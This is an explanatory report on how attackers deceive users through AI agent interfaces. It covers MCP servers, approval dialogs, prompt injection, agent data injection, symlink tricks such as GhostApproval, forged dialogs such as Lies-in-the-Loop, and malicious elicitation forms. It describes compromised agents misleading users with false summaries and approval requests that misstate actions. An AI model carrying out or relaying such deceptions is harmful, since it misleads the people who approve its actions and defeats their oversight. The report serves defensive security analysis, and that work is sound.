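# Social Engineering of Users Through AI Agent Interfaces

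## What does a person see and approve when an AI agent works for them?

Social engineering is the manipulation of people into giving up information or doing something that serves an attacker, as in phishing emails and fraudulent phone calls. A newer form uses deceptive text shown in the interface of an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. People who work with agents read the model's summaries, fill in forms, open links and answer approval requests, in which the agent's software asks them to allow or refuse an action. Any of these may contain text written by a stranger.

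Approval requests matter most because they come when a person can still stop an action. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This safeguard works only if the person can tell from the screen what is about to happen, which depends first on who wrote the text on it.

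### Hosts, clients and servers

Much of an agent's usefulness comes from software written by other people. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which outside programs, called servers, supply tools, data and text to an agent application. A server might give access to a mailbox, a database or a bank's payment system, and it may run on the user's own computer or elsewhere. Many people can write one. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists as its first design principle that servers should be extremely easy to build.

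The person uses the host application, which runs the model and draws the screen. For each server, it creates a client, a component that passes messages between the host application and that server. The host application is responsible for consent, so it enforces the security policies and handles the user's decisions about what to authorize. It also keeps the full conversation and sends each server only the part it needs, and no server can look into another.

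This isolation is limited because the model receives input from all the servers. In the Model Context Protocol documentation's example of an agent that plans a holiday, ready-made text from a travel server leads the model to call a tool on a separate weather server. The system is meant to work this way, so text from one server can trigger another server's tools.

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* sorts the three kinds of content that servers offer by who controls them. Tools are functions, such as sending a payment, and the model controls them by deciding when to call one. Resources are data, such as a file or a calendar, and the host application controls them and attaches them to the model's context, the text the model works from. Prompt templates, which the standard calls "prompts", are ready-made texts for common jobs, and the user controls them by picking one from a menu or typing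 a slash command.

Control here means deciding when to use something, regardless of who wrote it. A user who picks a template called "Pay an invoice" sends the model instructions that the server's developer wrote, and the user may not have read them. The model chooses tools by their names and descriptions, which also come from the server. The developer can add a title and an icon for the host application to display, so a tool's definition is written for both the model and the user.

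### One invoice, step by step

A bookkeeper at a small firm, for example, might use an agent application connected to two servers, one for the firm's mailbox and one for its bank. The bookkeeper asks it to pay the Norwood Print invoice that arrived this week. In this version of the example, nobody intends any harm.

That request is the only text in the exchange that the bookkeeper writes. The host application places it in the model's context with the list of tools from the two servers. The model picks the mail server's search tool and fills in the supplier's name. Searching a mailbox changes nothing, and the bookkeeper has already allowed it in the settings, so no approval request appears. The host application shows a small line on the screen, "Searched mailbox".

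The mail server returns the email, which a clerk at Norwood Print wrote. The software treats the clerk like any other outside sender, and anyone who knows the address of the bookkeeper's firm can supply text at this step. The email gives the amount, 1,840 euros, along with a due date and a bank account ending in 3307. The bookkeeper probably does not open it. Instead, the screen shows a sentence from the model saying that it has found the invoice, for 1,840 euros, due on Friday. Nothing on the screen indicates that the model wrote this sentence using facts from the clerk's email.

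The model then writes a second tool call. An MCP call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, here a payee, an account number, an amount and a reference. The bookkeeper has not pre-approved payments, so the host application stops and shows an approval request.

| What the approval request shows | Where the words come from |
|---|---|
| "Allow this action?", with buttons to allow or refuse | The host application |
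| "Send payment: pays a supplier from the business account" | The developer of the bank's server |
| Norwood Print, 1,840 euros, account ending in 3307 | The model, which copied them from the clerk's email |
| "This is the invoice you asked me to pay" | The model |

The bookkeeper clicks to allow it. The client sends the call to the bank's server, which makes the payment and returns a short confirmation. (Before paying, the server could also send the user its own question through a mechanism called elicitation.) The model reads the confirmation and writes the last line the bookkeeper sees, a statement that the invoice is paid.

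Everything went well, but the bookkeeper checked nothing against its source. The account number was right because the clerk gave the right one and the model copied it correctly. The tool description was right because the server's developer was honest. If the clerk had given a wrong number, the model had miscopied it, or the developer had lied, the dialog could have looked the same.

The standard leaves much of what a person sees and approves to the host application's developers. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the tool's inputs before making the call. These recommendations are worded with "SHOULD" rather than the "MUST" used for binding rules, and the standard prescribes no particular interface. One application may therefore show the bookkeeper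 the full account number while another shows only the tool's title. An earlier revision, the Model Context Protocol (2025), includes among its key principles that users must both consent to data access and understand it, but a click that records consent is weak evidence of understanding.

### Three targets for an attacker

The email could instead come from an attacker who wants the firm's money or secrets. The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows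 the instruction.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Engineers learned to prevent a comparable weakness in databases, SQL injection, by strictly separating the two. David C thinks it quite likely that prompt injection will never have such a remedy, and prefers to see the model as a "confused deputy", a component with high privileges that outsiders can get to act on their behalf. Agents that work by looking at a screen have the same problem. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes how screenshots, downloaded files and tool output all enter one context with no record of where each came from.

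Some attacks work by fooling only the model. Hidden text in the email might lead the model to forward a month of the firm's correspondence to an outside address. If the bookkeeper has already allowed the tool that does this, no approval request appears, and the attacker doesn't have to deceive the bookkeeper.

When an action needs approval, the attacker must also persuade the person, and can use the model to do it. The agent might state in its summary that Norwood Print has changed banks and that the new details are in order. The approval request shows the new account, the bookkeeper allows the payment, and the money goes to the attacker. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this agent-mediated deception in *Are You Sure?*. The attacker corrupts what the agent reads, remembers or uses, and the agent then deceives the person who trusts it.

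An attacker can deceive the user without making the model disobey anyone. If a bookkeeper's model copies a false account number from an otherwise ordinary email, it has done what the bookkeeper asked. A filter that searches incoming text for planted commands would find nothing, because the account number is not an instruction. It therefore helps to distinguish deception of the person from prompt injection, even though attackers will often use prompt injection to deceive the person.

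An attacker can also address the person directly. Server developers choose the titles and icons of their tools, and a server can ask the host application to show the user a form or a link. MCP does not guarantee that the name a server gives itself is unique. If another server sends a form under the name of the firm's bank, the bookkeeper may enter confidential details. The model need not write or read the request, so making it more resistant to prompt injection would not help.

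Research has so far focused on the agent. The Decoder's article *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* describes a paper that sorts attacks into six classes by target. Five target the agent's perception, reasoning, memory and actions, and networks of several agents. The sixth targets the human supervisor, whom a compromised agent might mislead with technical-sounding summaries or wear down with the volume of its output. Franklin, who co-wrote the paper, says that every class has documented proof-of-concept attacks and that attackers can chain them together. But the researchers call the human class largely unexplored, and a proof of concept does not show how many people would fall for an attack.

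### How this differs from phishing

Phishing messages typically arrive unsolicited, and many people have learned to treat them with some suspicion. Li and colleagues argue that people think differently once they have delegated a task to an agent. Like a manager waiting for a result, they ask whether the job is done, whereas the recipient of a strange email would ask whether it is safe. A phisher also has to trick the person directly, while agent-mediated deception starts with the agent, so the false message comes from a helper the person chose.

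This argument rests on psychology rather than measurement, and the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Skillful phishing has long imitated business that the victim expects, and fake invoices are a classic example. A deceptive form from a connected server also differs from phishing mainly in where it appears.

A bookkeeper who opens a fraudulent email can look at the sender's address, the phrasing and the layout, any of which may give the fraud away. An agent's summary of the email may keep the account number and omit those clues. The agent also restates the sender's false claim in the same fluent prose it uses for true information.

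### How the risk got its name

On December 9, 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose top-ten lists help developers and security teams set priorities, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to it, according to OWASP (2025). The list calls this problem "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" and ranks it ninth, as ASI09 (ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe it in the list's announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions".

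That sentence fits deception through the model. It fits a deceptive form from a server less well, because the form can deceive the user without any explanation from the agent. It also doesn't mention an attacker, so it would cover an agent's honest mistake if the agent explained it persuasively enough.

The announcement gives little evidence for ASI09. Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that the ten risks are not theoretical, but they name no case of this one. They do name cases for six of the other risks, including EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions made an AI assistant leak data.

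A lack of recorded cases does not prove that a risk is small. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* covers the August 2026 edition of another OWASP list, for language model applications in general. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams fight it hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. For agents, the record is growing. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP's 2025 report on agent security cataloged plausible threats, while the 2026 edition catalogs known vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and breach reports.

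Deception may also be missing from such records because the deceived person approved the action. *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, a post by Auth0, which sells login and authorization software, describes the agent in ASI09 as an untraceable "bad influence" because the human approves everything and performs the final, audited action, which makes the compromise hard to detect. Agents that operate a screen are even harder to trace. They act with the user's full session privileges, as *A Survey on Agentic Security* points out, so the logs cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If the 1,840 euros had gone to a fraudster, the firm's records would show an ordinary payment that the bookkeeper had authorized.

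## How can an approval request misdescribe the action it authorizes?

The bookkeeper's approval request is useful only if its wording, which came from several authors, matches the payment the software then makes. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) explains formally why the two may not match. The paper is about agents that operate a web browser, but its account applies to other agents with small changes.

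### The flaw in general terms

Call the action that awaits approval *a*. It has true parameters, written θ(a): the kind of action, where it goes, who receives something and how much. The person sees a description, σ, and approves if σ seems consistent with their intent, *I*. In the approval requests that Irshad and colleagues criticize, the software computes the description like this:

σ = f(ℓ, m)

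ℓ is a label from the web page, such as a button's wording, and m is text the model wrote. The page's author chooses ℓ and can also influence m, because the model read the page before writing. The true parameters θ(a) do not appear on the right-hand side, so the action can change while the description σ stays the same. An attacker succeeds by pairing a harmful θ(a) with a σ that fits *I*.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page's only button is labeled "Save draft" but sends 5,000 to an attacker. The model follows the user's request throughout, but the approval request takes its wording from the button, so the user approves saving a draft and the money leaves the account.

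In the invoice example, *a* is the call to the bank server's payment tool, and θ(a) is the payee, the account number and the amount, 1,840 euros. The label ℓ is the tool's title and description, and m is the model's sentence "This is the invoice you asked me to pay". If the host application showed only ℓ and m, the bookkeeper would see the same request whichever account the money went to, and it would always match the intent to pay Norwood Print.

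The host application in the example did better by also displaying the call's arguments, which belong to θ(a). But the bookkeeper never knew Norwood Print's account number, so *I* contains nothing to compare it with. People use agents to handle such details for them, and for those details "consistent with my intent" is a weak test even when the display is accurate.

Irshad and colleagues also measured how much protection an approval request gives when it is worded from the page's label. They ran 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, on a working browser agent with several models. Without an approval step, 78% of attack attempts succeeded, compared with 72% with the request. Part of this difference arose because the agent happened to reach the harmful action less often in the runs with a request (74% of attempts, against 83%). The request itself can have stopped only about 2% of attempts, the difference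 between the 74% that reached the harmful action and the 72% that succeeded.

This experiment used a program in place of human users. The program was designed to refuse only when the visible description named an alarming action that the task did not call for, such as deleting an account, so it approved any action with a harmless label. The result shows how little information the labels carried, but real people might be more suspicious or less attentive than the program.

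In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) likewise objects that users of programming agents approve a summary the agent itself wrote. Documented cases show that approval can fail in four ways. The description may be false. It may be true but omit the fact that matters. It may match the information the agent has, but an attacker has supplied false information. Or the software may carry out a different action from the one the person approved.

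### A false description

In September 2025 the software security company Checkmarx published an attack it named Lies-in-the-Loop, after "human in the loop", the usual term for requiring a person's approval. In *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, a developer asks Claude Code to deal with an issue that a stranger has posted on a public site. The developer sees what looks like a report of a serious security flaw, with a proposed fix and a question about whether to proceed. Pressing Enter runs a command of the attacker's choice, which opened the calculator in the demonstration.

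The approval request included the real command but was so long that the command had scrolled out of the window. The text still on the screen gave a false account of the action. A developer could have found the command by scrolling up far enough.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* covered Checkmarx's follow-up in December 2025. According to that follow-up, *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, the beginning of the request can look harmless too, so scrolling to the top may reassure the developer. An attacker can also falsify the one-line description that Claude Code attaches to a request. A person in a hurry is likely to rely on that line because it is meant to save them from reading the command. The bookkeeper's equivalent would be a request headed "Save payment as draft" above a call that sends the money.

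Checkmarx reported that every developer who tried the original attack approved the command. Darren Meyer, a research advocate at the company, repeated this in Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools* (2025). Neither account gives the number of developers or explains how Checkmarx chose them. The attack also failed in some runs because a model's output varies. The demonstrations show that competent people can approve such a request, but they are not enough to estimate how many would.

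### A true description that leaves out what matters

On July 8, 2026, the cloud security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, which describes a flaw in six AI coding assistants. In the attack, a developer asked an assistant to set up a project downloaded from the internet. Claude Code then displayed the prompt "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" In the project, project_settings.json was a symbolic link, which is an entry that points to another file. When the developer approved the edit, it changed a sensitive file outside the project, such as one that controls who can log in to the computer.

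That question contained nothing false, but it left out the destination, the only fact that would have made a developer refuse. That fact was available, because the model's reasoning had identified the file as "actually a zsh configuration file", meaning one that controls what runs when the developer opens a terminal. The approval request instead used the file's name, which the project's author had chosen. In the formal account's terms, the model's text m was right and the label ℓ was misleading, so a designer who worried only about a corrupted model would have overlooked this case.

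The six assistants did not fail in the same way, as Wiz's findings show:

| Assistant | What the person saw | Status when Wiz published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A request that named only the file in the project | Anthropic rejected the report; current versions warn |
| Cursor | The proposed change, under the name of the file in the project | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A request that named only the file in the project | Fixed |
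| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button, after the change | Fixed |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, after the change | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
| Augment | No request | Acknowledged, no fix yet |

Better wording in the approval request would not have been enough to protect users of Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf or Augment. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf let the user respond only after the file had changed, when an attacker might already have had access, and Augment never asked for approval.

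Another security company, Adversa AI, had reached a similar result with an attack it called SymJack, in which the coding agent Grok Build displayed an innocent-looking approval request. The Hacker News, reporting on GhostApproval, dates SymJack to May 2026 and says it affected six coding agents. It infers from the two independent discoveries that the agents share a design weakness, which is reasonable given how many products failed. It also reports no sign that anyone has used GhostApproval in a real attack.

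### A sincere description built on false facts

An approval request can reflect all the information the model has and still mislead the user. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks that pass off the attacker's text as information guaranteed by the agent's software.

The paper divides what a model reads into instructions, trusted data and untrusted data. In an email, the sender's address is trusted data because the mail service supplies it, while the body is untrusted because the sender can write anything there. Agent data injection disguises the attacker's text as trusted data, whereas ordinary prompt injection disguises it as instructions. Choi and colleagues class agent data injection as a form of prompt injection, although the model need not obey any planted command. It continues the user's task, but with false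 information.

One demonstration involved the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer asks the agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. The agent says the maintainer recommended a certain command and asks for approval to run it, but a stranger wrote the recommendation. When the developer approves, the stranger's command runs on the developer's computer.

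In another demonstration, a developer asks the agent to review a contribution to a project and merge it if it is safe. The attacker supplies a false record of the review step, so the agent never looks at the actual contribution, which is malicious. The agent then reports on harmless code and asks to merge.

Both approval requests could show the pending command exactly, without the mismatch that Irshad and colleagues describe. The deception is in the reason for the command. The false news that Norwood Print has changed banks would work the same way if the model attributed it to the supplier's usual contact.

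A third demonstration combined false facts with an omission. A user asks Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to summarize the reviews on a shopping page. The agent asks permission to click a page element but does not say which one or why. The user approves, and the click lands on "Buy Now" instead of opening more reviews. A legitimate click would have produced the same request, so the user has no basis for refusing this one. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives page elements unpredictable identifiers.

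Across six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, agent data injection succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts on data in a common structured format and in 33.3% to 100% on web page data. Choi and colleagues also tested it against defenses designed for agents, where it succeeded in up to 50.0% of attempts, compared with 0.0% to 0.7% for attacks that planted instructions. A filter may find no planted command, as with an ordinary email that contains a false account number. Defenses that check whether an action suits the user's task also fail, because the action does suit the task.

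These figures measure how often models misread data. Choi and colleagues did not test whether people approve the resulting requests, but judged from what the screen displayed that users are likely to do so. This is plausible, because a user would have to look outside the agent to find the error. The researchers acknowledge that a developer could catch the attack by checking the contribution by hand, but point out that this would defeat the purpose of delegating the review.

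OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Choi later told The Hacker News that the team had not heard of any fix, shipped or planned. As with GhostApproval, no one has publicly reported use of the attack outside research.

### Consent to one action while another runs

A description can be accurate when the user reads it but wrong by the time the action is carried out. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. In one of Irshad and colleagues' scenarios, a page displays the payee the user named, then substitutes the attacker when the payment is sent. The substitution succeeded both without an approval step and with a label-based approval request.

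Software can also exceed a person's consent without any switch, if the question is so broad that the person does not realize what a "yes" covers. Coding agents often begin with a folder-trust dialog, which asks whether the developer trusts the project they have opened. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) examined this dialog in four terminal-based agents. In all four, a malicious project could include its own MCP servers and make them start as soon as the developer accepted, with no further question. Such a server runs with all of the developer's permissions and can read passwords and files anywhere on the computer.

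The products differed in how much they told the developer, but they all had the same default answer:

| Product | Mentions MCP servers | Lists the servers | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |

Claude Code's dialog displayed the question "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". A developer could reasonably take "here" to mean the project folder, but the project's MCP servers could reach far beyond it. Before version 2.1, the dialog included a warning that the project's configuration could execute code and an option to trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled. Adversa AI regards the change as a regression.

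Adversa AI also compares this dialog with another in Claude Code, which appears when a project tries to turn off approval requests for the agent's own tools. That dialog shows a red warning, and its default answer is to exit. Servers supplied by the project get no such warning, even though they start without the model deciding to start them. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the stronger warning on one is an extra layer of defense and does not imply that the other lacks a boundary.

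Gemini CLI's dialog was the most informative, since a careful developer could see which servers were about to start. But the project's author chooses the server names, so an attacker can give a malicious server the name of an ordinary programming tool. Google has since deprecated Gemini CLI instead of patching an unrelated flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

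When Claude Code runs automatically on a company's build servers, no folder-trust dialog appears, because nobody is there to answer it. Adversa AI showed that the project's own servers still start in that setting. If the dialog makes the developer responsible, it is hard to say who has consented when the software skips it.

### Who is responsible when the user clicks "yes"?

Anthropic has given similar answers to three groups of researchers. It told Checkmarx that users must review approval requests carefully, "including scrolling up to see the entire prompt". It told Wiz that GhostApproval was outside its threat model, the set of attacks that a product's makers commit to preventing, because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. It told Adversa AI that a developer who accepts the folder-trust dialog consents to the project's entire configuration.

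There is a good case for this position. Developers use coding agents to build and test projects, which means running the projects' code, and a malicious project could also do harm if the developer ran it by hand. Anthropic has to draw a line somewhere, and the moment when a developer vouches for a folder is a clear place to draw it. The company has also held itself to that line by fixing a flaw, found by researchers at Check Point, that let a project's servers start before the developer had answered the dialog. Checkmarx disagreed with Anthropic's decisions but called its explanations consistent and clear.

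A company can also reject a vulnerability report and still improve its product. Claude Code now warns users about symbolic links that lead to sensitive files. But more warnings are not always better, because people who face many approval requests may check each one less carefully.

Wiz replies that informed consent requires accurate information. A developer who approves an edit to a project's settings has not agreed to let a stranger log in. The developer's earlier decision to trust the folder does not cover the edit either, because the edit changed a file outside that folder. The software could also have discovered the problem much more easily than the developer. It could have checked where the link led before requesting approval, whereas the developer would have needed a reason to suspect the file and then inspect it.

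The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Wiz says it has no definitive answer on whether a tool should protect people from deceptive projects. Adversa AI accepts Anthropic's right to define its security boundary and objects only that the dialog does not explain what the user is agreeing to. A company can consistently hold that a flaw falls outside its threat model and concede that its users did not understand what they were approving.

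The argument that users should read more carefully is strongest for the original version of Lies-in-the-Loop, where the user could have read the whole command. It is weak for the request that Wiz recorded in Claude Code, because the wording did not reveal the destination. To detect agent data injection, the user would have to repeat part of the agent's work. In TrustFall, the developer could have inspected the project's configuration files first, but would have needed to know that those files could start programs. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, doubts that many people know how to configure these tools safely. He told Help Net Security, in *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, that the details are not obvious, "especially for vibe coders", people who program mainly by instructing a model.

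Anthropic and Wiz also appear to disagree about when the warning about symbolic links was introduced. On July 7, 2026, Anthropic told Wiz that it had shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and published a screenshot of a request without a warning. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onward show one. The warning may have existed earlier without appearing in the case Wiz tested, but neither company has explained the discrepancy.

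Wiz says that a majority of the vendors chose to treat GhostApproval as a vulnerability and fix it. Only three of the six had shipped fixes when Wiz published, so reaching a majority requires counting at least one of the two that had only acknowledged the report. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that one of the three was Google, which owns Wiz. The fixes show that vendors could address the problem, but a company may fix a flaw without accepting that users were deceived.

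The official records support that reading. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), Amazon's security bulletin, describes the Amazon Q Developer flaw as a failure to validate symbolic links, fixed in version 1.69.0 of the underlying software. MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), an entry in the public catalog of software flaws, describes a Cursor agent that could write outside the project without approval, fixed in version 3.0. The US government's database, which NIST (2026) maintains, also classifies the Cursor flaw as improper handling of links. Wiz had proposed an additional category for GhostApproval, the misrepresentation of critical information in a user interface. Someone who searched these records for cases of deceived users would probably miss both flaws.

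Amazon's bulletin also covers a separate flaw in which commands from a malicious project's configuration could run automatically. Amazon says this happens only if the user trusts the project when asked, but it still classed the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it. That decision does not prove Anthropic wrong, but it shows that a vendor can ask developers to trust a folder and still take responsibility for some of what happens afterward.

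Microsoft's position is closer to Anthropic's. In November 2025 it declined to classify a Lies-in-the-Loop report about its Copilot Chat as a vulnerability. Microsoft said the behavior required several unusual actions by the user and did not reproduce reliably, and that the company assumes people review and trust the code they choose to run. Microsoft had reason to be cautious, because Checkmarx's own demonstration changed how the request looked only after the user had answered it.

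The dispute continued in October 2026. Forever Security had found that a file in a malicious project could read the rest of a developer's disk through the browsers built into several coding tools. Anthropic and Microsoft both declined its reports, citing the folder-trust dialog, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Yet Anthropic accepted as valid a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. Gal Weizman of Forever argues that the dialog gives users "zero protection" because a coding agent is unusable in an untrusted folder, so everyone clicks "Trust". He offers no measurements, but if he is even roughly right, developers click the button more because they want to start work than because they have judged the project safe.

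## How can software connected to an agent address the user directly?

In the cases above, deceptive text mostly reached people through approval requests for the agent's actions. An MCP server can also show the user its own text and, in some applications, a whole page of its own design. These channels differ in which software renders the content and whether the content passes through the model.

| Channel | Who writes it | Who draws it | Does the model take part? |
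|---|---|---|---|
| Names, descriptions and icons | The server's developer | The host application | Yes, it reads the descriptions too |
| Prompt templates | The server's developer | The host application | Yes, after the user picks one |
| Resources | The server supplies titles and contents | The host application | Yes, once the host application attaches them |
| Elicitation forms | The server | The host application | It need not |
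| Elicitation links | The server writes the message and the address | The host application asks for consent, then a browser shows the page | No |
| Sign-in and consent pages | The server's operator or another company | A browser | No |
| Interactive panels | The server | The server's page, inside a frame from the host application | Partly |

Where the model takes no part, a test of the model would not record the deception.

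### Names, descriptions and icons

When a user connects a server, the host application usually displays a name and perhaps a description, both written by the server's developer. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added an optional server description and let developers supply icons for tools, resources and prompt templates, according to the protocol's *Key Changes*. An icon helps people recognize a familiar service, but anyone can copy it.

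In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined what a malicious server could do if everyone else were honest and the host application worked correctly. They give the attacker three possible goals: taking over the computer that runs the server, manipulating the model, or deceiving the user. In one example, a malicious server calls itself "official-paypal-server", while PayPal's real server is named "paypal-mcp-server". In the example a model trusts the wrong server, but a person reading a list of servers could make the same mistake. The name can also mislead people after they connect the server, because the host application may display it beside the server's templates and resources.

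Since July 2026, the standard has recommended that servers identify themselves in every result. The host application can then display a name each time, but the server still chooses that name. An application could instead display the server's address or a name that the user gave the server.

Host applications typically show a tool's description to the user once, when asking for approval, but give it to the model at every turn. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, showed that text in a description can reach the model without being visible to the person reviewing it. Rashidi proposes an approval view that shows exactly what the model will receive. For instance, an application could show a placeholder for every character it cannot display. The reviewer would then know that the description contained hidden characters, which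 is reason enough to refuse the server.

A tool's description can also change after the user has approved it. Rashidi tried eight ways of planting text in the information a server sends about its tools, including this one, and MCP did not require fresh approval for any of them. A server can notify the client that its list of tools has changed, but the notice only means that the client should fetch the list again. The July 2026 revision of MCP redesigned these notices, but its changelog, also titled *Key Changes*, lists no new requirement to ask the user for approval.

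An application can close this gap by keeping a copy of the approved description and asking the user to approve it again if the text changes. Honest developers edit their descriptions too, so users would get more approval requests. Rashidi's tests used a reference client and show what the protocol permits, but a particular product may already protect users better.

### Menus and attachments

A user picks a prompt template but does not write it, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a template contain several messages, each marked as coming from the user or from the assistant, meaning the model. If the bookkeeper picks a template called "Pay an invoice", it could therefore add a message in the bookkeeper's name stating that someone has already checked Norwood Print's new bank details, even though the bookkeeper never said so. MCP does not require the host application to display the full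 text first. It does require implementations to validate template inputs and outputs to prevent injection attacks and unauthorized access. That rule is sensible against malformed or malicious input, but it does not enable an application to detect a false statement in plain English.

Templates can also ask the user to fill in details, and the server can suggest completions. Zhao and colleagues list both as features an attacker could exploit, by collecting more information than the job needs or by manipulating the suggestions. Their list of attacks also includes luring the user into picking a template and distorting what the user meant to ask.

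The host application has more control over resources. According to the Model Context Protocol, it may show them in a list, let the user search them, or attach them automatically. The server supplies each resource's title and description, and can add hints about whether the content is for the user or the assistant, when it last changed, and how important it is on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means "effectively required". A dishonest server could offer a file titled "Norwood Print, verified bank details" and mark it as changed today and of the highest importance. If the server also marked it as for the assistant only, an application that followed that hint might give the file to the model without showing it to the bookkeeper.

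The standard's security rules for resources cover addresses, permissions and file paths. They protect data from improper access but do not cover whether a resource's title is true. Zhao and colleagues describe resources that impersonate other resources, return distorted or inconsistent contents, or carry planted instructions.

Zhao and colleagues divide the attacks into twelve categories. Six involve resources and prompt templates, three involve tools, and three involve the server's public description, configuration and start-up code. The researchers built demonstration servers for every category and found the attacks effective across a range of host applications and models. Success depended on the design of the host application, the model's safety training and the user's awareness.

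### Forms and links

Elicitation is the most direct channel because it is designed to let a server question the user. MCP introduced it in its June 18, 2025 revision, initially only through forms. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), the server sends the message "Please provide your GitHub username" with a description of the field to fill in, and the client displays the form. Servers could ask only for simple values, such as text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. The standard barred them from requesting sensitive information but did not define the term. It recommended, but did not require, that applications make clear which server was asking and offer a way to refuse.

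The ban was a problem for honest developers, whose servers sometimes need a password or a payment. About five weeks later, Barbettini and Dawson (2025) proposed a solution in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*. They argued that without a standard mechanism, developers would use workarounds such as asking for API keys (secret codes that give a program access to a service) in ordinary forms. Under their proposal, the server sends a link, and the user enters the secret on a web page that neither the client nor the model can see.

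In its revision of November 25, 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) adopted links, defined sensitive information as secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions, and made its main recommendations for clients mandatory.

A further revision on July 28, 2026 changed how servers send these questions. Servers had previously sent them as requests of their own, although the standard described them as nested inside other features. Now a server can send a question only in reply to the client. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent calls the bank server's payment tool. The server returns an interim result that contains a question. The host application displays the form, the bookkeeper answers, and the client sends the original call again with the answers attached. The server then completes the call or sends another question. It can also send questions this way when the user picks a prompt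 template or when the client reads a resource.

This keeps a server from interrupting a user who has asked for nothing. It also means that a form appears during a task, when a question seems natural and the user wants the task to finish. The June and November 2025 texts recommended that clients limit how often servers could ask questions. The July 2026 text no longer includes that advice, perhaps because every question is now tied to a client request. However, a server may still answer each new attempt with another question.

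The current Model Context Protocol specification sets these duties, among others:

| Duty | Who has it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Never use a form to ask for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials; use a link | Server | Binding |
| Make clear which server is asking | Client | Binding |
| Offer clear ways to decline and to cancel | Client | Binding |
| Let the user review and change the answers before sending a form | Client | Binding |
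| Show the target domain and the full address, and open the link only with explicit consent | Client | Binding |
| Do not fetch the page in advance, and open it where neither the client nor the model can inspect it | Client | Binding |
| Put no clickable addresses in a form | Server | Recommended |
| Use encrypted (HTTPS) addresses outside development | Server | Recommended |
| Highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses | Client | Recommended |

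The specification treats clicking "No" as declining and closing the window as canceling, and it suggests that the server may ask again later if the user cancels. Its wording on refusal is slightly inconsistent, because it requires clients to provide clear options to decline and cancel but says in a later list only that they "SHOULD" let users decline at any time.

Some of the proposal's protections became weaker in the standard. Barbettini and Dawson's text allows only encrypted addresses, while the standard recommends them. They also wanted to ban addresses in forms, so that a client could refuse to make any of them clickable and users would be less likely to follow a malicious link. The standard only recommends that connected software keep addresses out of forms and that clients not make them clickable.

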